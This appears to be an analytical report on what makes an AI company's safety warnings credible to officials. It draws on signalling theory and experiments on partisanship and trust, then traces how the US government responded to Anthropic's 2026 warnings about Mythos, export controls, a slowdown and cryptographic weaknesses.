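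A costly signal can be more convincing than talk alone. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea for hiring, where employers can't directly see how able an applicant is. Kurlat and Scheuer summarize the model in Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*, as one in which education teaches workers nothing useful but takes more effort from the less productive ones. Suppose a degree brings $70,000 in extra pay, and an able worker would make the effort to get it for $40,000, but a less able one only for $100,000. Only able workers will get the degree, so employers can rely on it. If everyone would make the effort for $40,000, everyone would get the degree, and employers would learn nothing from it. *Signaling Games* (2007), a reference article on such models, calls this outcome a pooling equilibrium, because every type of sender gives the same signal.

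Risking a large loss therefore makes a company's objection more believable only if the risk would deter insincere companies more than sincere ones. Anthropic's refusal put its Pentagon agreement at risk, but the company would have risked just as much if it had not believed its own objection. A company that thought its model would kill the wrong people would also have avoided something terrible by refusing, while a cynical company would have gained only publicity. An official who thinks the publicity was worth more than the contract has no reason to take the refusal as evidence of sincerity.

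A company that sacrifices something to object can also be honestly mistaken. Suppose half of the habitual objector's 60% false-alarm rate came from posturing and half from sincere misjudgment. A sacrifice large enough to stop all the posturing would cut the rate to 30%, and a warning would then raise the official's estimate to about 43%. To raise it further, the company would need more accurate tests, since a larger sacrifice would only show that it was sincere.

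If the penalty for objecting is too severe, even sincere companies will keep quiet. An administration that punishes objectors makes the remaining objections more believable, but it will hear fewer of them and miss some that are right.

### When an ally objects

Theoretical work gives some support to Scott Alexander's argument that a loyal supporter's objection can sway officials when an opponent's can't. In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) modeled how a rational decision-maker uses imperfect advice. Myers (1998) applied the model to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to a policy's bad consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

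Calvert found that a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek out advisers who favor her existing view. An objection from a fellow supporter is more likely to change her mind than one from a habitual critic, because she can predict what the critic will say.

But the critic may know much more than the ally, and AI companies usually know more about their models than anyone else in politics does. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first exclude the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser, so expertise can make up for only a limited amount of political distance.

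Calvert's argument could support either side in the Anthropic dispute, depending on which bias officials had in mind. A company that sells AI models normally wants to sell more of them, so a warning that its product is unfit for a job is surprising, and officials should listen. A company that campaigns for AI regulation can be expected to call AI dangerous, so the same warning is unsurprising. Anthropic both sold models and campaigned for regulation. Michael's complaints about the company's "policy bias" suggest that he thought of it mainly as a campaigner. An official who thought of it mainly as a vendor would have had more reason to believe its warning, even with the same information about Claude.

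### Experiments on journals and scientists

In October 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how this affected trust in the journal. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans online and randomly assigned half to read a summary of the endorsement and half to read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Both groups then answered questions about the journal, and Zhang compared the answers of people who preferred Trump with those of people who preferred Biden.

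Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63, which are large effects for a short message. Among Biden supporters, trust in *Nature* as well informed rose by only 0.11, and trust in its impartiality did not change significantly. The endorsement did not noticeably change either group's opinion of how well Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic.

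Zhang also let participants choose among sources for articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so they had a practical reason to want good information. About 37% of Trump supporters who had not seen the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had.

The loss of trust in *Nature*'s knowledge is the most worrying result for a company that gives technical warnings. An endorsement is some evidence that a journal is biased, but very weak evidence about whether it understands vaccines. If officials reason the same way, a company that takes sides in an election might lose credibility even on questions where its expertise is obvious.

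The damage was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had been sure *Nature* would not endorse anyone as among those who had been sure it had endorsed someone. That is what we would expect if people were learning something new about the journal. It also suggests that another political act does less harm to a source people already consider political. Officials had been complaining about Anthropic's politics for months before it donated to Public First in February 2026, so the donation may have done little more to reduce trust in the company.

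One of Zhang's results points the other way. Participants read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement trusted the journal less than those who did not, but they were about as likely to accept the statement. Most Americans probably already had firm opinions on climate change, and whether they believe a warning about an unfamiliar AI model might depend more on how much they trust its source.

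Zhang's main finding has held up well. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalyzed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that the endorsement had reduced trust in scientists generally. *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journals Decrease Trust in Science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reported three new experiments with 6,281 people, covering endorsements from 2020 and 2024. Trust in science fell, mainly among moderates and conservatives. The result for moderates matters because a company might assume that a partisan act offends only the other party.

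All of these experiments measured opinions right after people read about an endorsement, so they do not show how long the loss of trust lasts.

Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, studied individuals instead of institutions. They showed 1,704 Americans five profiles of invented scientists and randomly varied each scientist's gender, field, seniority, university and politics. Participants learned each scientist's politics from a short Twitter biography and a real tweet, then rated the scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table gives the difference in credibility from a politically neutral scientist.

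| Scientist's politics | All participants | Democratic participants | Republican participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Neutral scientists did best overall, and the researchers replicated the main findings with another 2,000 people. The sizes of the effects are less certain than the overall pattern, because the large penalty for strong Republicans may partly reflect the tweets the researchers chose.

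An AI company dealing with a Republican administration might benefit slightly from mild political agreement. In the right-hand column, mildly Republican scientists gained 3% in credibility among Republicans, but they lost 18% among Democrats. Strongly Republican scientists lost credibility even among Republicans. If officials judge as these participants did, a company that sides with the party in power should expect to gain little credibility and to lose more when the other party takes over.

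The researchers also tested whether scientists can avoid the penalty by sticking to their own subject. They showed participants economists who shared politically charged research, some of whom also signaled a political affiliation. Republicans found economists less credible for sharing research that conflicted with Republican views, even when the economist didn't signal a party, and a left-leaning signal lowered credibility further. Anthropic's objection to surveillance carried a similar risk, because the subject was politically charged however neutrally the company phrased the objection.

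Zhang cites a more reassuring experiment from 2017, in which Kotcher and colleagues found that climate scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating climate policies. Alabrese and colleagues note that scientists who supported nuclear power were an exception. Zhang's explanation is that supporting a policy is milder advocacy than telling people how to vote. If that is right, Anthropic risked less credibility by supporting export controls or a transparency law than by funding a group whose Democratic arm spent money on a congressional race.

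None of these experiments tested the ally in Calvert's model. The invented scientists were not warning against something their own party wanted, *Nature* did not endorse a candidate it might have been expected to oppose, and none of the speakers lost a contract by speaking. The experiments are good evidence that visible partisanship reduces trust among people on the other side, but they don't show how much more credible a warning becomes when it comes from a loyal supporter or loses the speaker a contract.

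### Why officials may judge differently

Studies of the public do not show how officials judge a company's warnings. The participants in these experiments spent a few minutes rating strangers and had little at stake. An official can question the company's engineers, order tests and draw on years of dealings with it, which should make a partisan first impression matter less. But a political appointee has a party, a president to please and a policy to defend, so she might be more partisan than an ordinary voter.

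Professional experience in judging sources doesn't seem to remove the bias. Alabrese and colleagues repeated their main experiment with 135 journalists, who rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones. The 5% penalty for Democratic scientists was too small to distinguish from chance, probably because many of the journalists were liberal. Conservative journalists were about as biased against Democrats as liberal ones were against Republicans. The sample was small, and a journalist choosing an opinion piece is in a different position from an official deciding about a weapon.

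A case from the 1980s is closer to government, though it is only one person's recollection. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke recounts a 2006 interview with Frank Press, Jimmy Carter's science adviser and later president of the National Academy of Sciences. Pielke asked why the Academy had never studied the technical side of "Star Wars," Ronald Reagan's missile defense plan. Press said that roughly 60% of the Academy's members had signed a petition against the plan. He believed that politicians would therefore have dismissed any report from the Academy, even one by a balanced committee.

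Press was predicting how officials would react, and nobody tested his prediction. Pielke also has a position to defend, since he has argued for two decades against scientists using institutional authority for partisan ends. Still, the story shows a harm the experiments can't measure. An organization that expects officials to ignore it may not bother to produce the evidence that could have persuaded them.

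### Public opinion on the Pentagon dispute

Officials may care what the public thinks of Anthropic's objection for electoral reasons, even if they judge the evidence differently. On February 25, 2026, two days before Hegseth's deadline, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 75% agreed that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Agreement with this factual part of Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons differed little by party, at 77% among Democrats and 73% among Republicans.

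The parties disagreed more about who should decide. When the question set out the trade-off, 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans said companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology. Most Republicans (54%) supported using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, compared with 28% of Democrats. Many Republicans must therefore have accepted that AI was too unreliable but still wanted the government to be able to overrule the company. Hegseth seems to have taken a similar position in his meeting with Amodei.

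Among survey respondents who had heard of the dispute, 50% said penalizing Anthropic was government overreach, and 35% said it was necessary for national security. Republicans were split, with 44% calling it necessary and 39% calling it overreach. But 56% of all respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

Two weeks later the split was much wider. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12, after the president's order and the designation:

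| Voters | Sided with Anthropic | Sided with Hegseth and the department |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 31% |
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |

Republicans may well have turned against Anthropic because Trump did, but the two polls don't establish this, since they asked different questions of different groups. Morning Consult asked people who knew about the dispute whether a penalty was justified. Change Research described the dispute to all its respondents and asked them to choose between Anthropic and a named member of Trump's cabinet, which probably encouraged people to answer by party.

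Some Trump voters gave reasons that had nothing to do with party. One compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers to use its forks right-handed, and another thought a company that accepts government money can't dictate how the government uses the product. Both are everyday versions of the administration's argument about who decides how a product is used.

Responses about surveillance also vary with the question's wording. In the Morning Consult poll, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, and 30% called it necessary for safety. When Quinnipiac University asked in late March about the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes," 45% were in favor and 44% against (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Republican voters also had reservations about surveillance. In an early March poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), only 17% of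 Republican likely voters wanted Congress to renew certain warrantless surveillance powers without reforms.

When Morning Consult asked people whom they trusted most to make decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies and 14% chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board was the most popular group at 22%, while 25% weren't sure. A company that wants the public to believe its warnings may do better to have an outside body confirm them, though even the independent board fell far short of a majority.

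Republicans' and Democrats' views of particular companies don't follow the dispute very closely. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of well-known American brands, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic's gap was 1 point, less than three months after the president called it a "radical left" company. Anthropic ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

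This fits the idea that a company loses one side's trust when people associate it with the other, as *Nature* did, but the poll can't establish the cause. The gap also grew for Nvidia, Meta and other technology companies, and Democrats had become more skeptical of AI in general. Many Americans may not have connected Anthropic with the dispute. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), also from May, most people knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart, although several praised Anthropic for its position on military use and surveillance. The Harris poll first included Anthropic in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score to show whether the dispute changed its reputation with either party.

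## How the US government received later warnings from the same company

Reputation rankings measure what the public thinks of a company, not how officials respond to its warnings. Anthropic brought US officials several warnings after February 2026, while it was suing the Pentagon. Its political standing changed a good deal over those months, so comparing the officials' responses gives a rough test of how much standing mattered. The test is rough because the warnings also differed in kind and in the evidence behind them.

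### The Mythos briefings

In late March, Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that Mythos, a model it had not yet released, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The company's political standing was very poor at the time, only a month after the president's order against it.

Anthropic gave briefings on Mythos to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models. A company official told Nextgov/FCW that the briefings covered everything Mythos could do, in both attack and defense (*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026).

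Officials responded quickly. In the week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, four other AI developers and two security firms, according to the newsletter article *The Zero-Day Monster*. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned bank executives to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal (2026).

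Outsiders could check much of the warning. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including every major operating system and web browser, and the makers of that software could confirm each one. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to about 50 organizations to find and fix flaws, rather than releasing it publicly. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos and called it a "step up" from earlier models.

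But most of this evidence became public after Bessent met the bankers. He must have relied on the company's briefings or on government tests that nobody has described. Passing on a warning to bankers also committed him to very little.

David Sacks had accused Anthropic of scaring people to win favorable regulation. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him asking whether this warning was another part of the company's "Chicken Little routine." He decided it was "more on the real side," because a model that gets better at writing code will also get better at finding bugs and combining them into an attack. He could accept the warning without trusting Anthropic, since he already had a reason to expect the danger.

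### The White House talks and the agencies' interest

On April 17, Amodei met with Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. According to Axios, both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's dealings with the rest of the government. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive." When reporters asked the president about it, he said, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

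One official told Axios that every agency except the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's technology. But four days later, Axios reported that the NSA, which is part of the department, was already using Mythos. Judge Lin later cited the government's talks with the company as a reason to doubt that officials feared sabotage.

The government had no settled policy on access to Mythos. The federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, emailed people involved about safeguards needed before "potentially releasing a modified version" to agencies. A spokesperson for his office then denied that it was giving agencies anything, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). CISA had received a briefing but did not have access to the model.

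Mythos is a weaker test of whether officials believed the company because the agencies also had reasons to want the model. They could use it to find security holes in their own networks, and intelligence agencies could also use it against adversaries. A second official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using a "cyber weapon" to find "friendly ears in the government." The same warning might have received less attention if the company had had no tool to offer.

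Still, the warning affected policy toward other AI companies too. By early May, officials were discussing government review of powerful models before release, an idea they had mocked when Biden's administration pursued it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the change to Mythos. The White House was also more cautious than Anthropic about who should have access to Mythos. It opposed the company's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, partly on security grounds.

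On June 2 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers and the government to work together on new models. Anthropic's discussions with Bessent helped officials develop it, according to a Reuters report that Sunil (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic-White House tensions ease, but AI firm still labeled a security ‘risk’*. The White House had invited Amodei to an earlier signing ceremony but canceled it because Trump disliked some provisions. That same week, Hegseth refused to reconsider the company's designation as a supply chain risk.

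### The June export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newest model with strong safeguards for general use, and gave a few trusted organizations Mythos 5, which had fewer. Amazon, an Anthropic investor, then found a weakness in Fable's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent about it on June 11. This time another company was warning the government about Anthropic's product, and Anthropic was saying that the danger was minor.

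On June 12, at Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that export controls were coming. The letter imposing them required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationalities at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. When Amodei called back to say the order would take the models offline, Lutnick said that was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

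Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It also said that weaker models already on the market could produce the same results. Cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not say whether it ran them before the order.

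Amazon's warning would have been persuasive even to an official with no opinion of Anthropic, since investors rarely report faults in products they profit from. Anthropic's reassurance was the kind any vendor would give. Officials also had only about a day to judge a model with unusual hacking abilities that its safeguards were meant to block. They could reasonably have wanted time to investigate, but that does not explain why they gave Anthropic so little to respond to.

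Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one complained that colleagues who had argued for giving the company a chance now regretted it. The government's side said Anthropic had not honored the June 2 order and had at first refused to do anything about the weakness. A source close to the company denied the refusal, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A few weeks earlier, the White House had also threatened export controls after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic ended that access, and its side said the threat had not been necessary.

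Politics somewhat influenced how officials received the company's defense. Matters got worse when Anthropic enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat," though the expert's party had no bearing on whether the weakness was serious. A White House official insisted that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated, but described the same trouble communicating with the company.

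The treatment of other developers gives a partial comparison. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) reports that on June 26 a second developer announced it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The developer is not named, but it was probably OpenAI, since Axios reported the next week that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold. Being on better terms with the administration evidently did not exempt a company from restrictions. But the second developer received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after launch. Anthropic had reportedly received a request too and turned it down. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted pulling Fable voluntarily.

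The order also relied on an unusually broad reading of the law. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds, and the Commerce Department had previously advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The government did not publish the directive (Just Security, 2026). Anthropic had said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

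### How Anthropic regained access

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show it had dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA decided the first changes were not good enough and asked for more. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, who could go through the model's behavior line by line with government specialists, took a larger part in the talks.

On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Axios reported that Fable still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, although other agencies thought it was safe. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a new filter stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more requests that were harmless. Anthropic also said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily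 strong.

Testing could make up for much of the missing trust, because specialists could try the safeguards, reject a repair and try the next one whatever they thought of Amodei. But Anthropic also gave the government much of what it wanted. According to a letter described by DW, Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. He kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic didn't meet these commitments. Anthropic also promised officials early access to new models and staff to help test them. It is therefore hard to know how much the test results persuaded officials and how much the concessions did.

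### Disagreement between Commerce and the Pentagon

Lutnick's own explanation points to Anthropic's concessions. On September 2, asked whether he trusted Amodei, he said yes, because "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." The next day, Emil Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the Department of War and its contractors. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported both remarks.

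Michael was right about the law, because Judge Lin's August ruling had voided only one of the two designations. But each official was also judging the company by how it had responded to his own department. Anthropic had eventually met the Commerce Department's demands, but it had never dropped the red lines that the Pentagon wanted removed.

A developer's standing can vary greatly from one office to another. Anthropic had lost the support of the Pentagon's leaders by February but had gained Bessent's by April. He pushed for the White House to deal with the company again, and in June he took Jassy's call. Judging by that episode, his role was more to pass on warnings about AI than to protect Anthropic.

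### The call for a slowdown

In September Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of increasingly powerful AI systems. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him. Trump rejected the idea within two days, telling reporters in Ireland on September 13 that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (MPR News, 2026). He said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

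This is the most useful case for judging whether political standing determines how a government treats a safety request. Altman had courted the administration, and OpenAI's president was a major Trump donor. If a friendly executive's support were enough to get a safety request accepted, this request should at least have received a hearing. It would also have held back the executives' own companies, which should have made them more believable.

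However, Trump may have seen the proposal as Amodei's. The New Indian Express (2026) linked the president's remarks to Amodei's appeal, and later that month Trump's allies circulated talking points to the White House about Amodei's connection to effective altruism. Amodei's involvement could have hurt a proposal that would have done better from Altman alone, though Altman's support was not enough for it to succeed.

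The evidence was also harder to check than a list of software flaws. Officials can test current models, but the argument for slowing down depends partly on forecasts of what later models will do and whether developers will be able to control them. Trump disputed those forecasts as well as the proposed slowdown.

### The dinner and the White House Accord

Two weeks after dismissing the warnings, Trump hosted Amodei for dinner at the White House, their first one-on-one meeting. According to Axios, Trump invited him personally after a scheduling conflict kept Amodei from a state dinner with other technology executives. Months earlier, some people had advised against such a meeting because they thought Trump would find Amodei too odd.

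Amodei's opponents tried to influence Trump before a White House dinner by circulating a brief written in the style of the president's posts. They accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties," and cited the Pentagon dispute as proof that he did not trust the president. Curi (2026) described the brief in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* but could not establish who wrote it. Its writers evidently believed that loyalty would matter to Trump, but the dinner went ahead (CBS News, 2026).

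Two days later, on September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general and that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments. In December, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

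Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had already planned to see the AI executives on September 29, so the dinner cannot have prompted that meeting. The dinner may have affected what they agreed to, but no public evidence shows that it did. Safety advocates gained something from the accord, because outside auditors can find problems that a company would prefer to overlook. But only the companies made commitments. Trump did not agree to a slowdown or give up any authority over how the government uses AI.

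### Amodei's November plan

Amodei then asked for legislation, but not for a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government evaluators working inside the leading developers, and government power to block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, so that people had time to examine it.

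Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). By then he had left his job as the White House's AI czar for a presidential advisory council, so his reply was not the administration's formal answer. He had accepted Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April, even though he was just as suspicious of the company then and its relations with the White House were worse. Accepting that warning only required him to agree that models capable of hacking were dangerous, whereas accepting the November plan would have required him to support laws that he thought would benefit the company proposing them.

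A critic can consistently accept a warning and reject a law based on it, but worse relations can't explain why Sacks's response changed.

### The cryptography disclosure

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods.

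The government had already acted on December 2, when the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for the move to the new standards to speed up immediately. Eight technology companies backed the call, as *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat." The two messages were compatible but left even cybersecurity experts unsure how worried to be, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. On December 5 the White House promoted the companies' statement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised cooperation between the companies and the government and mentioned the accord.

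The NSA urged a change to the country's encryption partly because of what Anthropic had reported, even though the NSA's parent department was still excluding the company as a supply chain risk. These positions are consistent if specialists could check the mathematics for themselves. After a briefing from the US, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

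This case can't show how officials would have treated a warning from Anthropic alone, because OpenAI also reported a weakness. Two developers finding such problems separately was itself good evidence. Outsiders also can't tell how quickly the government responded, because the companies did not disclose when they found the problems.

### Relations, evidence and cost

Better relations explain little of how the government responded to Anthropic's warnings. Officials took up the Mythos warning when the company's standing was near its worst, and much of the improvement came afterwards, because of Mythos. They imposed the export controls after two months of warmer relations. Trump dismissed the slowdown eleven days after Lutnick said he trusted the company.

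Anthropic's relations with officials probably mattered more for its access to them and how roughly they treated it than for whether they accepted its safety objections. Bessent's interest helped Amodei get to Wiles, and in June some officials' anger with the company may have turned a request into an order. Access and milder treatment help a company in favor, but less than the power to get a safety objection accepted would.

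The government's responses fit better with how easily the evidence could be checked. Specialists could confirm the software flaws and the cryptographic weaknesses, and officials acted on both. The slowdown and the November plan relied more on forecasts and were less successful. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic without testing its claim about autonomous weapons, and in June the controls stayed in place for weeks while outside experts disputed the reason for them. Good evidence seems to help, but officials are not always willing to act on it.

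The remaining factor is how much officials had to give up to do what the company asked. After the Mythos briefings they had to alert banks and plan for attacks, and the disclosure about cryptography hastened a change the government already wanted. Much of the burden fell on other people. But a slowdown would have conflicted with Trump's aim of winning the AI race, and the red lines would have reduced the military's discretion. In June Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation that followed from the red lines, and Michael was still defending it in September.

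So officials often acted on warnings about hazards but did not accept Anthropic's limits on the government's conduct. The slowdown is an exception, because it was a response to a hazard and would have restricted companies, not the army. The November plan fits the pattern even less well, since it would have given the government more power. Perhaps officials' response depends on whether a request gets in the way of something they want, regardless of whose conduct it would restrict.

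OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract may be an exception on the other side. The department accepted a clause about its own conduct, in this case surveillance of Americans, although lawyers disagree about how much the clause prevents.

The explanation that officials refuse to act because of the downsides is also easy to stretch, because almost any refusal can be described that way. The export controls are evidence against a simple version of it. They took some of America's most capable models offline for nearly three weeks, under an administration whose stated priority was innovation, and caused a backlash abroad. Officials accepted these consequences because they thought the hazard was serious, or because they were angry with the company, or both.

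This evidence comes from a handful of cases in which the company's relations with the government, the strength of its evidence and the burden of acting on its warnings all changed together. The public also knows only about disclosed warnings, and officials may have ignored others in private. There is no public record of Anthropic asking for a new limit on the government's own conduct after relations improved, so the dispute over the red lines is still the only known case involving such limits.

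| Warning or request (2026) | Anthropic's standing | Evidence officials could check | What acting would cost officials | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines, February | Poor and getting worse | Reliability testable; surveillance objection mostly moral | Limits on the military's own discretion | Designation and government-wide ban; one exclusion still in force |
| Mythos and cyberattacks, March–April | Very poor, with lawsuits under way | Software flaws; tests of the model | Little: alerts, planning and meetings | Quick action; many agencies wanted access |
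| Weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, June (Amazon's warning, which Anthropic disputed) | Improving at the White House, poor at the Pentagon | Amazon's report; tests of the safeguards | Lost access to leading models; backlash abroad | Export controls, lifted after fixes and new commitments |
| Slowdown, September | Good at Commerce, poor at the Pentagon | Present abilities, but the case relied partly on forecasts | Slower progress in the AI race | Trump dismissed it; a voluntary accord followed |
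| Legislation, November | Better at the White House, poor at the Pentagon | Much the same as for the slowdown | New laws and slower development | Sacks called it "regulatory capture" |
| Weak cryptography, reported before December 2 | Cooperative with the White House, still excluded by the Pentagon | Mathematics that specialists could verify | Faster work on a change already planned | NSA call for an immediate speed-up |
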